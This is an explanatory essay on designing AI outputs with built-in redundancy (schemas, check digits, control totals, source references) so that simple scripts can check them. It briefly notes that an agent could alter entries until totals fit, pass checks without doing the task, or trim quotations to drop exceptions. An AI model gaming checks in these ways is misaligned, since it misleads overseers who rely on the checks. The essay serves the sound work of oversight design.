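# Designing AI outputs with built-in redundancy so that overseers can check them mechanically

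## Why an answer that can be checked is worth more than an answer alone

Built-in redundancy is information that an AI system includes with its answer so that a simple program can check the answer without redoing the task. Information in an output is *redundant* if a program could derive it from the rest of the output or from the inputs. For example, the total at the bottom of a column of figures is redundant because the figures already determine it, so a total that doesn't match them reveals a mistake.

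Suppose a company's AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks on its own) receives 40 supplier invoices and writes a payment report. The report has one row per invoice, with the supplier, invoice number, date, amount and bank account, and the total to pay at the bottom. The accounts manager, who must decide whether to release the money, is the *overseer*, the person or organization that decides whether to rely on an AI output. The agent is the *producer*. A *checker* is a fixed program, simpler than the producer, that judges an output by rule. In this example, it is a short script that reads the report and returns "accept" or "reject".

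If the report is only a list of payments, the manager can either redo the agent's work or trust it. Redoing the work is tedious but possible for 40 invoices, and not feasible for 40,000.

### People read more slowly than AI systems write

Software companies already face this shortage. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the amount of code in each change grew by 105.9% in a year, while the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. If the two increases multiply, each developer now submits about three times as much code as a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell. Meta responded with a system that uses rules, a risk score and an AI reviewer to clear low-risk changes, and leaves the rest to people. Changes cleared this way cause production incidents at one-fiftieth the rate of other changes,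 but much of that gap may exist because the system selects the safest changes.

People often don't review AI output. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that half of the pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code) from AI agents get no review comments, compared with 37.9% of those from people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that this happens because the cost of automating a task falls faster than the cost of verifying the result, so companies deploy unverified work instead of waiting for reviewers, and hidden risks accumulate. This is a prediction from an economic model, but the pull request figures fit it.

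Having a second AI system review the first one's output may not be enough to keep up with the volume. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI review had no less difficulty keeping up. This is only a correlation, and perhaps the most overloaded teams adopted AI review first. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026) argues more generally that better generators let one person produce many more plausible papers with almost no extra effort, and that better verifiers don't cancel this out, so papers themselves must be designed to be easier to check. Developers in Murphy-Hill's survey said one of the most useful strategies was to shift the burden of review toward whoever writes the change. When the writer is an AI, building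 redundancy into its output is one way to do that.

Answers that can be checked mechanically are worth more because machines can take over some of the checking, which saves scarce human time. *Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models checking as a share that machines can scale up and a remainder that takes human time. Suppose the accounts manager has ten hours a week for payment reports and a full check takes thirty minutes. The manager can then check twenty reports a week, however many the agent writes. If a script takes over two thirds of the work on each report, the manager can check sixty.

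How much of the checking a script can do depends on the task, but checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trial division takes up to 23 attempts, while checking that 83 and 97 are its factors takes one multiplication. When checking is easy, even an unreliable AI can be useful. The essay *Automation and Validation* points out that an AI that is right 90% of the time could be very valuable if its user can tell which 10% is wrong. Otherwise, the user has to treat every answer as suspect.

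In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a mass release of results from an unreleased model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 722 papers on 372 open problems. Some came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), summarizing a report in The Verge, puts the number at 300 of 719 manuscripts. One 199-page paper proves that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in a region that nobody could previously rule out. The formal statement of that theorem takes nine lines, so a mathematician who wants to know whether it holds can read those lines and have a computer check the proof. For the manuscripts without a Lean proof, somebody has to read the argument. Even when a proof has been checked, people still have to understand its ideas, and Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*,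 thinks further uses would come from that understanding.

### The ninth bit and the second entry

The simplest form of redundancy in computing is the parity bit. Computers store and send data as bits, ones and zeros, usually in groups of eight. A parity bit is a ninth bit, which the sender chooses so that the total number of ones is even. The group 10010001 contains three ones, so its parity bit is 1. If noise flips any one of the nine bits, the receiver counts an odd number of ones and rejects the group. The receiver can do this without a copy of the original or any knowledge of what the data means. Parity catches any odd number of flips but misses any even number, because the count of ones is then still even, and it never shows which bit flipped. Richard Hamming's codes of 1950 add more redundancy, using three check bits for every four bits of data, which is enough to locate a single flipped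 bit and correct it.

A redundant part is useful only if an error in the answer can leave it unchanged. Some older computers would not run without memory that stored parity bits, so manufacturers made "fake parity" memory, which stored no parity bit and instead computed a valid one from the data each time the computer read it. The check could never fail, even when the data was corrupted.

Merchants had used the same idea for centuries. In double-entry bookkeeping, every transaction is recorded twice, as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another. The earliest surviving double-entry books are those Amatino Manucci kept for a merchant partnership in 1299 and 1300, and Luca Pacioli published the first description of the method in 1494. When a firm buys a machine for $2,000 in cash, the bookkeeper adds $2,000 to equipment and takes $2,000 from cash. At the end of the period, the bookkeeper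 lists all the balances, and total debits must equal total credits. If somebody wrote $200 on one side, the totals differ by $1,800, and the bookkeeper looks for the error. The check doesn't catch a purchase that was entered as $200 on both sides, recorded under the wrong account, or left out, because the totals still match.

### Programs that check their work

Computer scientists turned the idea into a theory of correct programs in the late 1980s. *Designing Programs That Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1989) is the central paper. Until then, someone who wanted to know whether a program was right could test it on a sample of inputs, which leaves the other inputs untested, or prove it correct for all inputs, which is extremely laborious for large programs. A checker gives a narrower guarantee than a proof, covering only the one output the user has.

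Kompella and Adleman (1991), in *Fast Checkers for Cryptography*, reproduce Blum's definition. Let P be any program that is supposed to solve some problem, I the input of interest, and k a number that sets how sure the user wants to be. The checker may run P on inputs of its own choosing and may toss coins. It must satisfy two conditions:

1. If P is correct on every input, the checker outputs CORRECT with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.
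2. If P is wrong on I, the checker outputs BUGGY with probability at least 1 − 1/2^k.

With k = 20, the chance of a wrong verdict in either case is at most about one in a million. The definition deliberately allows either verdict when P is right on I but wrong on some other input. A checker could meet both conditions simply by running another program known to be correct and comparing the answers. To rule this out, Kompella and Adleman require the checker to be much faster than any program that solves the problem.

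Their own checker deals with modular exponentiation, the calculation used in RSA encryption, which raises a to the power b, divides by m and keeps the remainder. The checker uses the rule that a^b times a^f equals a^(b+f). Suppose P returns 5 as the remainder when 3^5 is divided by 7. The checker picks a random exponent, say 2, and runs P on 3^2 and 3^7, which returns 2 and 3. Multiplying the first two results gives 5 × 2 = 10, which leaves remainder 3 and so matches the result for 3^7. If P had returned 4 for 3^5, the checker would have got 4 × 2 = 8, which leaves remainder 1, and caught the mismatch.

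Checking that the program's answers are consistent with each other isn't enough, because a program that always answers 1 passes this test every time (1 × 1 = 1). The full checker therefore starts from cases it can test directly, such as 3^1 = 3, and works up to larger exponents. It still needs far fewer multiplications than computing the answer does. For an exponent b, the number of multiplications grows with log log b for the checker and with log b for the fastest known way to compute the answer. If b is 2,048 bits long, log log b is roughly 11 and log b is roughly 2,048, before constant factors.

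Blum's second condition holds for every program P, including one written to fool the checker. But the definition assumes that P is a fixed function, which gives the same answer to the same question whatever came before. A language model that can see the earlier questions may not behave this way. In *On Checkers, Self-Testers, and Self-Debuggers*, Mori and Itoh trace program checking to interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that can adapt its answers.

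In later work, the program outputs extra data with each answer, as certifying algorithms do. *Program Correctness through Self-Certification* describes this as transferring trust from a complex, unverified program to a simple, verified one.

### What a passed check means

Blum's two conditions are generally called *soundness* and *completeness*. Soundness means that the checker never accepts a wrong output, or does so only with a stated small probability. Completeness means that the producer can always present a correct output in a form the checker accepts. A script that requires a domestic bank code in every row of the payment report is incomplete if one supplier banks abroad, because no correct report can pass.

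Both properties are relative to a *specification*, which states exactly what a correct output must satisfy, in a form that a checker can test. For the payment report, it might require that each invoice appear exactly once, that each amount equal the amount on the invoice, and that the total equal the sum of the rows. A script that only adds up the rows is a sound check of the total, but it can't check whether each amount matches its invoice.

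Most practical checks are neither sound nor complete, and two measured rates describe them better. The *detection rate* is the share of wrong outputs that a check rejects, and the *false alarm rate* is the share of correct outputs that it rejects. If the agent writes 1,000 reports, 100 of them wrong, and a script rejects 80 of the wrong ones and 45 of the 900 good ones, its detection rate is 80% and its false alarm rate 5%. (How many of the accepted reports are still wrong depends also on how often the producer errs.)

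Finally, the *trusted base* is everything that must be right for a passed check to mean anything. For the payment report, that includes the script, the specification, the computer that runs the script and the scans of the invoices. The specification is usually the weakest part. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expects AI-written proofs to make formal verification of software cheap, because a small proof checker will reject any invalid proof. The hard part then becomes knowing whether the proved properties are the ones people cared about. This problem arose with OpenAI's mathematics release. Four days after it, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

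### Six additions to a payment report

The agent could add any of the following to its 40 rows:

- With typed fields, the amount column admits only numbers and the date column only dates, so a script can reject "approx. 1,200".
- Totals, including a count of the invoices, let a script notice a row that went missing.
- References give the file and line from which each amount came, so that a script can look there for the same figure.
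- For a second derivation, another run of the agent extracts the amounts from the original files without seeing the first report, and a script compares the two.
- A certificate is extra data that lets a checker confirm an answer without redoing the work: if the agent claims that an earlier transfer of $18,400 already settled some of the invoices, it lists which ones, and a script adds them up instead of searching through a trillion possible combinations.
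- A formal proof could establish that the program which schedules the payments never pays the same invoice twice, whatever invoices come in.

Checks differ in which errors they can catch. Suppose that invoice 17 is for $1,280. If the agent writes "twelve eighty" in the amount column, the report is not *well formed*, and a script can detect this without the invoice. If the agent writes $1,820 in the row but counts $1,280 toward the total, the report is well formed but not *consistent*, because its parts disagree. If the agent writes $1,820 and then adds up its own rows, the report is consistent but wrong, and only a comparison with the invoice will expose the error.

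Every figure in the report can match the documents and the report can still be false, because the invoice may be forged or the goods may never have arrived, in which case the company does not owe the money. Rearranging the agent's output cannot reveal this, so the overseer needs outside evidence, such as a delivery record or a call to the supplier. This problem hardly exists in pure mathematics, where the statement of a theorem contains everything the theorem is about, but it arises wherever an output describes the world. *Automation and Validation* describes a formally verified collision-avoidance program for aircraft whose guarantee held only for objects flying at precisely constant velocity and precisely the same altitude, conditions in which aircraft would have little need of the program.

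An overseer considering any of the six additions therefore needs to find out how much human checking it actually replaces, how much it reduces accuracy or increases computation or length, and whether the producer can pass the check without doing the task.

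## Typed formats, check digits and control totals

Typed fields and totals are the cheapest of the six additions to the payment report. Typed fields come from a *schema*, which lists the fields an output must contain, the type of each one (text, number, date) and sometimes the values it may take. Most schemas for language models describe JSON, a text format that puts each value after the name of its field. One row of the payment report might look like this:

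`{"invoice": 17, "date": "2026-11-03", "currency": "USD", "amount": 1280.00}`

The schema for this row could require a whole number for the invoice, a date, one of three currencies and an amount in digits.

### How software enforces a schema

A script can check a finished report against the schema and reject it if it doesn't match. Many systems also use *constrained decoding*, which makes it impossible for the model to break the schema.

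A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software around the model picks one. Constrained decoding changes how the software picks:

1. Before the model starts, the software compiles the schema into an automaton, which is a set of states with rules for which characters may come next in each state. *Automata-based constraints for language model decoding* (2024) points out that a finite number of states is enough for an ordinary schema, because the schema limits how deeply fields can nest. A schema that refers to itself, such as one for a family tree, also needs a stack to keep track of open brackets.
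2. At each step, the software finds the tokens that the current state allows and sets the probability of all others to zero. *XGrammar* (2024) speeds this up by working out most of these masks in advance.
3. The software scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and picks a token.
4. The new token moves the automaton to its next state, and the cycle repeats until the last bracket closes.
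5. An ordinary parser reads the finished text into fields.

Suppose the model has just written `"amount":` and the probabilities for its next token are 50% for "12", 10% for "18" and 40% for "approx". The schema allows only digits here, so the software removes "approx" and scales up the other two, to 83% for "12" and 17% for "18". This prevents a malformed amount but makes a wrong one more likely.

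Sometimes the schema allows only one continuation. In an example from *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026), only the text `, "age":` can follow `"name": "Maria"`, so the software inserts it without waiting for the model to pick each token. Enforcing a schema now adds little time. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports speeds close to those of unconstrained generation.

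### Valid form, wrong content

Constrained decoding guarantees that a finished output has the right fields with the right types. An output that hits its length limit before the last bracket closes is still invalid, although some software prevents this by ruling out any token that would leave too little room for a valid ending. Models have also had trouble with very large schemas. In February 2026, *ExtractBench* reported that frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produced no valid output on a financial reporting schema with 369 fields.

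The guarantee doesn't extend to the values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting data from texts, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4 satisfied the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values exactly matched the answer key, and only 46.9% of its outputs were right in every field. Some of these errors are harmless, because exact matching gives no credit to a model that writes "United States" where the answer key has "American". But a schema can't be used to distinguish a harmless mismatch from a wrong amount.

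Enforcing a schema also removes a warning sign, because a malformed answer often means that something went wrong. A script can reject such an answer, or discard it before taking a vote among several. Once the software forces every answer into the right form, a format check detects no errors, like a parity check on fake parity memory.

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured this on three models small enough to run on a phone. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid, and about 80% of those were wrong. With constrained decoding, nearly all outputs were valid and 89% were wrong. The models were too weak for the tasks, so these error rates are a poor guide to stronger models. But the payment report would have the same problem if one invoice were too smudged to read. A schema that requires an amount forces the agent to write some number, and the accounts manager can't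 tell it from the others. A schema that also allows the value "unreadable" avoids this.

A narrow constraint can also repair an answer. In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) asked models to join the last letters of four names. One model correctly listed a, a, d and y, but then wrote "aaday". When the software allowed exactly four letters, the model wrote "aady". This rule raised the accuracy of Llama 3 8B, an older small model, from 53.6% to 71.0%. The rule uses redundancy between the question and the answer, since the number of names determines the number of letters. But once the software enforces the rule, overseers can no longer detect a mistake from the answer's length.

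### Check digits

A check digit catches slips inside a single field. The issuer of a number computes an extra digit from the others and adds it to the end. Most credit card numbers end in a check digit computed by a rule from Hans Peter Luhn of IBM.

Suppose a supplier wants to issue the account number 3847. Starting from the right, the supplier doubles every second digit (here the 7 and the 8), subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up:

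- 7 doubles to 14, which becomes 5.
- 4 stays 4.
- 8 doubles to 16, which becomes 7.
- 3 stays 3.

The sum is 19. The check digit must bring it to a multiple of ten, so the digit is 1 and the full account number is 38471. If the payment agent copies it as 38971, the sum with the check digit included is 25, and a script rejects it.

Luhn's rule catches every single wrong digit, because doubling and subtracting gives each of the ten digits a different value. It also catches every swap of two neighboring digits except 09 and 90, which contribute the same amount. For example, mistyping 38471 as 38741 changes the total from 20 to 26, which is not a multiple of 10. The rule misses swaps of two digits with one digit between them, so 37481 passes. It also misses some changes to repeated digits: 22 can become 55, 33 can become 66, and 44 can become 77. In 1969 Jacobus Verhoeff published a more complicated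 check digit that catches all swaps of neighbors.

If a model invents a number, the number has a one in ten chance of passing the check. The check also works only if the check digit comes from the supplier. If the agent misreads 3847 as 3897 and then calculates the check digit itself, it gets 38976, which is a valid number for the wrong account.

### Control totals

A control total does for a whole batch what a check digit does for one number. Suppose invoices 15 to 18 come from one repair firm, and each shows a printed total. The firm also sends a monthly statement as a data file, with the number of invoices and the totals for parts, labor and delivery. The agent reads the scanned invoices and fills in the entries and the printed totals. A script then adds up the rows and columns.

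| Invoice | Parts | Labor | Delivery | Sum of row | Total printed on invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 300 | 210 | 20 | 530 | 530 |
| 16 | 620 | 350 | 30 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 17 | 750 | 940 | 40 | **1,730** | **1,280** |
| 18 | 410 | 160 | 20 | 590 | 590 |
| Sum of column | 2,080 | **1,660** | 110 | 3,850 | |
| Total on statement | 2,080 | **1,210** | 110 | 3,400 | |

The record count is right, since the table has four rows and the statement lists four invoices. One row total and one column total are both off by $450, and they cross at the labor charge on invoice 17. Subtracting 450 from 940 gives the correct entry, 490. (The difference is divisible by 9, which is typical of swapped digits.) Together, the two totals make it possible to locate and correct the error, as Hamming's codes do for a flipped bit, while either total alone would have shown only that its row or column contained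 an error.

If the agent had skipped invoice 16, every remaining row would add up, but the count and all three column totals would not match. If it had put $100 of labor under parts, the row would still add up, but two column totals would not match. Swapping the numbers of invoices 15 and 16 would not change any total, so these checks would miss it. They would also miss errors in dates or bank accounts.

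How much a matching total proves depends on who computed it. If the agent adds up its own entries, the total tests only the agent's arithmetic. The row totals in the table are better, because the agent copies them from the invoice and the script does the adding. They test transcription: a slip passes only if the agent misreads an entry and the printed total by the same amount, or makes two slips that cancel out. The column totals are better still, because trusted code takes them directly from the supplier's file. The agent has no part in producing them, so they test the entries themselves. (An agent that can see any of these totals could still alter entries until they fit.)

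Aggarwal, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025), in *Information Extraction From Fiscal Documents Using LLMs*, used copied totals on a large scale. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract the 2020–21 finances of the Indian state of Karnataka from 1,054 pages of tables. The documents print totals at several levels, and some totals appear in two places. Scripts ran 2,311 checks, of which 1,952 passed. Two copies of the same total matched 96% of the time, while sums of entries matched the printed total 80% of the time, probably because one wrong entry makes the whole sum wrong.

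Each of the 359 failures came with a location. One report identified a row on page 3 where two of the four yearly columns didn't add up. A person can look up 359 places much faster than they can reread 1,054 pages. But nobody had a correct version of the data to compare with, so it's unknown how many errors the checks missed.

Details of the checking script can weaken a control total. *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025) describes an invoice checker that allows a 0.5% difference for rounding, which lets through a $100 error on a $20,000 invoice. It also skips any sum with a missing field, so a model that leaves a difficult field blank escapes the check. In *Invoice Information Extraction* (2025), an extraction tool passed 93% of consistency checks, such as whether the net amount, tax and rounding add up to the gross amount. It got 94% of fields right,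 but only 91% in the line items. Sums over the whole invoice don't test whether each line item has the right description.

### The dispute over what formats cost

All of these checks require the model to write in a fixed format, which may make its answers worse. Tam, Wu and colleagues started this debate with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024), which tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks, with up to nine variations of each prompt. On grade-school math problems, Llama 3 8B scored 75.1% in ordinary text and 48.9% when the prompt prescribed a JSON schema. On another task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before reasoning. On the classification tasks, however, a fixed format sometimes improved the results.

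*Say What You Mean* is Kurt's reply for .txt, a company that makes constrained-decoding tools and so had a commercial interest in the answer. He objected mainly that the prompts weren't equivalent. One of the JSON prompts told the model to use a tool without naming the tool, the fields or JSON. Kurt wrote better prompts and reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B. Structured output did slightly better on all three, scoring 78% against 77%, 77% against 73%, and 44% against 41%.

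Kurt also showed how much measured accuracy depends on the way final answers are extracted. On one set of answers that Tam and colleagues had recorded, a strict search pattern gave an accuracy of 35%, and a more flexible one gave 61%. That gap is as large as the loss on the math problems.

*CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) gave a theoretical reason to expect some loss. If the schema allows only "yes" or "no", the model must work out the answer in a single step, and a model with a fixed number of layers can do only a limited amount of computation in one step. If a widely believed conjecture about complexity classes is true, that isn't enough to solve every instance of some problems, such as determining whether a path connects two points in a network. The limit disappears if the model can write out its reasoning first.

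CRANE therefore leaves the reasoning free and constrains only the answer. The model writes freely until it produces an opening marker, `<<`. The software then enforces the grammar until the closing marker, `>>`. On math problems whose answers are formulas, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 38% with CRANE, compared with 29% both with constraints throughout and with no constraints. Across nine models, CRANE beat the best alternative by 2 to 10 points. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar switch from free to constrained writing.

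### Measurements on newer models

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured separately how asking for a format and enforcing it affect accuracy. It tested ten models on math, science and logic problems in four formats. On the six open-weight models (models that anyone can download), asking for a format in the prompt reduced accuracy by 3.9 points on average, and enforcing it reduced accuracy by another 1.6. Three newer closed models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only asked for a format. But one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, fell by 59 points on math when the software enforced XML, because it wrote placeholder answers instead of doing the calculation. It did not have this problem when the software enforced JSON.

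Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, also found that a small schema reduces Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy little or not at all. On hard math problems, the model scored 90.3% with a light schema that had one field for reasoning, slightly above the 88.7% it scored in ordinary text. Its score fell to 52.5% with a JSON schema much bigger than the other study's. The description of that schema ran to 1,774 characters and required fields for the known values, the approach and a verification of each step. Haiku ran out of space on 49% of its answers, and with four times the space it scored 84.0%.

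Stronger models can probably use bigger schemas without losing much accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% in Fan's main test with or without the large schema, but two later reruns with that schema gave 60% and 63%. Fan attributes the lower scores to changes on the provider's side, but the reruns still make the result less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on competition math, a difference of seven problems out of 133, which could be chance.

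Studies still disagree about whether enforcement does harm. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that asking for JSON slightly raised accuracy in some cases and slightly lowered it in others, while enforcing it lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B. In *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026), enforcement raised one weak model's score from 0% to 75% and lowered Hermes 4 405B's from 92.5% to 35%.

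In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion and offer a proof. Let P be the probability that the unconstrained model writes the correct answer, and let Z₁, Z₂ and so on be the total probability of the allowed tokens at each step along the way. Under constrained decoding, the probability of the correct answer is

P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T),

where T is the number of steps. Each Z is at most 1, so the result can't be smaller than P. If P is 0.3 and the allowed tokens hold 60% of the probability at one step and all of it at the others, the chance of a correct answer rises to 0.5.

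The proof assumes that the prompt and the reasoning stay the same and that the schema admits the correct answer. If the model has to reason inside a JSON field, enforcement can change the reasoning, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also counts an answer as correct only if it is in the required format, which matters a lot in the paper's experiments. Llama 3 8B rose from 42.1% to 71.8% on grade-school math when the software enforced the JSON schema, but only 58.7% of its unconstrained outputs had been readable. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, tried to recover answers from malformed outputs, so they would have counted many of these as correct.

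The better scoring rule depends on the purpose. Recovering the answers makes sense for testing whether formats damage reasoning. But if an overseer relies on a script, an answer the script can't read is a failure, because somebody has to read it by hand. By that standard, enforcing the format looks better than only asking for JSON, at least for models that often get the format wrong.

Researchers agree much more on the remedy, which is to let the model reason first and format afterwards. Lee and colleagues had models answer freely and then rewrite the answer in a second pass. This significantly improved results in 42 of 72 comparisons on open-weight models and worsened them in 2, but it roughly doubled the number of tokens. Fan's version brought Haiku from 54.3% back to 82.0% with the large schema. Switching to constrained writing within a single answer adds fewer tokens. When Nguyen and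 colleagues extended the last-letter task to eight names, Qwen3.5-9B scored 62.7% with enforced JSON throughout and 70.5% when only the final answer was constrained, which took fewer than 15 extra tokens.

Most of these tests use math and logic puzzles. Copying amounts from invoices takes less reasoning, so the loss may be smaller, but a small model can fail even on simple requests. Ray had a model with 1.5 billion parameters turn requests, such as one for a 30-minute meeting, into calendar entries. When Ray's prompt specified JSON, every output was valid and 91.5% were right. When the software enforced the same schema, every output was still valid but only 48% were right. Nearly all the errors were in the duration, and in one case the model booked 180 minutes instead of 30. Accuracy stayed at 91.5% when the model wrote its entry first and ordinary code then repackaged it.

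## References that tie each statement to its source

A reference such as "invoice_17.pdf, page 1, line 22" shows the accounts manager or a program where to check whether invoice 17 is really for $1,280, which checking the output against a schema can't confirm.

### Letting a program copy the values

One way to stop a model from miscopying numbers is to have a program do the copying. Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards verifiable text generation with symbolic references*, built a system called SymGen that works this way. The model receives structured data and writes ordinary text, but wherever a value belongs, it writes the name of a field. For the payment report, it might write:

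`Pay {{ invoice_17.amount }} to {{ invoice_17.supplier }}.`

A parser then replaces each field name with the value from the data, and the manager reads "Pay $1,280 to Hartley Repairs." Hovering over the amount shows which field it came from. The model can also write a calculation, such as the sum of two fields, for the parser to compute.

The model never writes the amount itself, so it can't swap the digits. If it names a field that doesn't exist, the parser inserts "undefined", which is easy to notice. But it can still pick the wrong field, such as the amount before tax, or write something false around a correct value. SymGen also needs structured data. If the invoices are scans, another system has to extract the amounts first, and the parser will copy any amount that system misreads.

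The models rarely picked the wrong field. Three of the authors judged every reference in summaries of 20 basketball games, and found 99.77% correct with GPT-3.5 and 99.52% with GPT-4. For comparison, a program searched the text for each value in the data and linked it to its field. Only 35.40% and 46.10% of those links were correct, respectively, probably because a number like 30 can be one player's points and another's minutes. A text search can't determine which one the writer meant, so it helps if the model records the field as it writes.

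The older models were somewhat less accurate when they included references. Out of 32 questions about company finances, GPT-3.5 answered 30 acceptably in ordinary text but only 21 with field names. GPT-4's count fell from 30 to 28, or to 29 if it first wrote an ordinary answer and then added the references, which takes about twice as many tokens.

Sixty people then checked game summaries for errors. In the faulty summaries, one number came from the wrong field and was off by at most two. People decided 20% faster on average and felt 5% more confident when they could see the references, but they were no better at finding the errors.

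Anthropic now offers a similar commercial feature for ordinary documents, which splits them into sentences that Claude can cite. According to the feature's documentation, *Citations*, the software itself extracts the cited text, which guarantees that every citation points to a real place in the documents. It doesn't guarantee that every value has a citation, so Anthropic advises developers to check for missing ones. The software developer Simon Willison notes that Matt Yeung had earlier described this pattern as "Deterministic Quoting", but that building it took complicated code.

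### Checking that a quotation exists

If the model writes the quotation itself, a program has to check it afterwards. The simplest check searches the cited document for the quoted string and rejects the quotation if it isn't there. An invented sentence will almost never pass, but a very short invented quotation might, because a phrase like "is recommended" appears many times in a medical guideline.

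This check needs little computing power, even for millions of quotations, but it rejects some accurate ones. *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction* (2026) describes a database of plant and animal traits with 5.4 million supporting quotations, of which 90.12% matched the source text exactly. Many of the other 536,000 may be accurate too. For example, the database stores a backslash before every quotation mark, so any quotation that contains a quotation mark fails the check.

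Models also shorten quotations in legitimate ways. For *GRACE* (2026), a dataset of questions about Canadian law, a model often joined the opening of a legal provision to the relevant subparagraph and skipped the text between them. An exact search would have rejected these quotations as fabricated, so the checker also accepts a quotation if it matches once differences in spacing and punctuation are ignored, or if all its fragments appear word for word in the same act. It discards any question with a quotation that passes none of these tests.

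Each relaxation lets through some errors that an exact search would catch. Suppose a contract requires payment within 30 days unless the goods are defective. The agent could omit the exception by quoting only the words on either side of it, and every fragment would match. *OpenNovelty* (2026), a system that assesses whether research papers are original, goes further and accepts any quotation that scores above 0.6 on a measure of similarity, so a quotation that has lost the word "not" might pass. However, if the system concludes that an earlier paper undermines a claim of originality but can't verify a supporting quotation, it automatically withdraws that conclusion.

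### Whether the quotation supports the claim

A genuine quotation may still not support the sentence it accompanies. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They gave 14 models 222 clinical questions and sections from four medical guidelines, and told the models to attach a short verbatim quotation to every claim. A program checked whether each quotation occurred in the cited section, allowing for differences in formatting. An AI judge then decided whether the quotations supported every point of the claim. In a sample of 70 cases, the judge agreed with one human annotator on 91% and with another on 89%.

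| Model | Claims with a verified quotation | Claims fully supported by their quotations | Fully supported with a stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 75.6% | 88.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 73.5% | 82.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 37.1% | 54.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 33.1% | 45.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 24.9% | 30.9% |

The program still caught many bad quotations from Claude Haiku 4.5, rejecting 31% of that model's quotations. But every quotation from Claude Opus 5 passed, so the check couldn't separate that model's supported claims from its unsupported ones.

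Most of the shortfall came from details that the quotations didn't cover. For example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should take low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but the quotation didn't include the starting week. Quotations very rarely contradicted their claims. Claude Opus 5 also wrote longer sentences than GPT-5.4, and longer sentences need more support, but this explains only part of the gap. Among claims under 25 words, Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59.3%, compared with 81.0% for GPT-5.4.

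Most of the claims had a basis in the guidelines. When the AI judge searched the sections that Claude Opus 5 had read, it found enough of the missing evidence to raise the share of supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. So the incomplete quotations are a poor guide to which claims are wrong, and a clinician who wants to verify a claim has to open the guideline, which the quotation was supposed to make unnecessary. The stricter prompt asked for a passage that supported every point of the claim, rather than a short passage. It raised the rate of full support by about 11 points on average and made the quotations 27% longer.

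Judging whether a source supports a claim takes a person or another AI system, unless the claim is precise enough for a formal certificate. AI judges can miss a wrong citation when the cited text is on the right topic. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models detect legal citations that point to the wrong page of the right case. GPT-5 detected 55.5% of these errors and Claude Opus 4.6 detected 36.5%. The models tended to accept a page that dealt with the same dispute without checking whether it made the specific point.

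Most of these examples contained a verbatim quotation. In 92% of the ones GPT-5 missed, the quoted text didn't appear anywhere on the cited page, so a text search would have caught the error. A revised prompt raised GPT-5's detection rate to 68.8%, but also raised its false alarm rate from 11.6% to 16.9%. It makes more sense to run the text search first and have the AI judge only the quotations that pass.

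### What visible references do to readers

If no program checks the references, people have to, and they seldom do. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), Ouyang and Narechania asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine chat systems. The students hovered over or clicked on fewer than 25% of the references in every system. The click rate was highest in ChatGPT, at about 12%. The students were still highly satisfied with most of the systems. Many experts don't check references thoroughly either. *GhostCite* (2026), a study of invalid citations in research papers, surveyed 30 peer reviewers, and 76.7% said they didn't.

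References nevertheless make people trust the answer more. In *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026), Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues observed 20 people using Microsoft's Copilot in a web browser. Citations made the answers seem more trustworthy, although the participants felt no need to check them. Earlier research summarized in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) found that people who followed the sources became better at telling when to rely on an answer, but some still relied on wrong ones.

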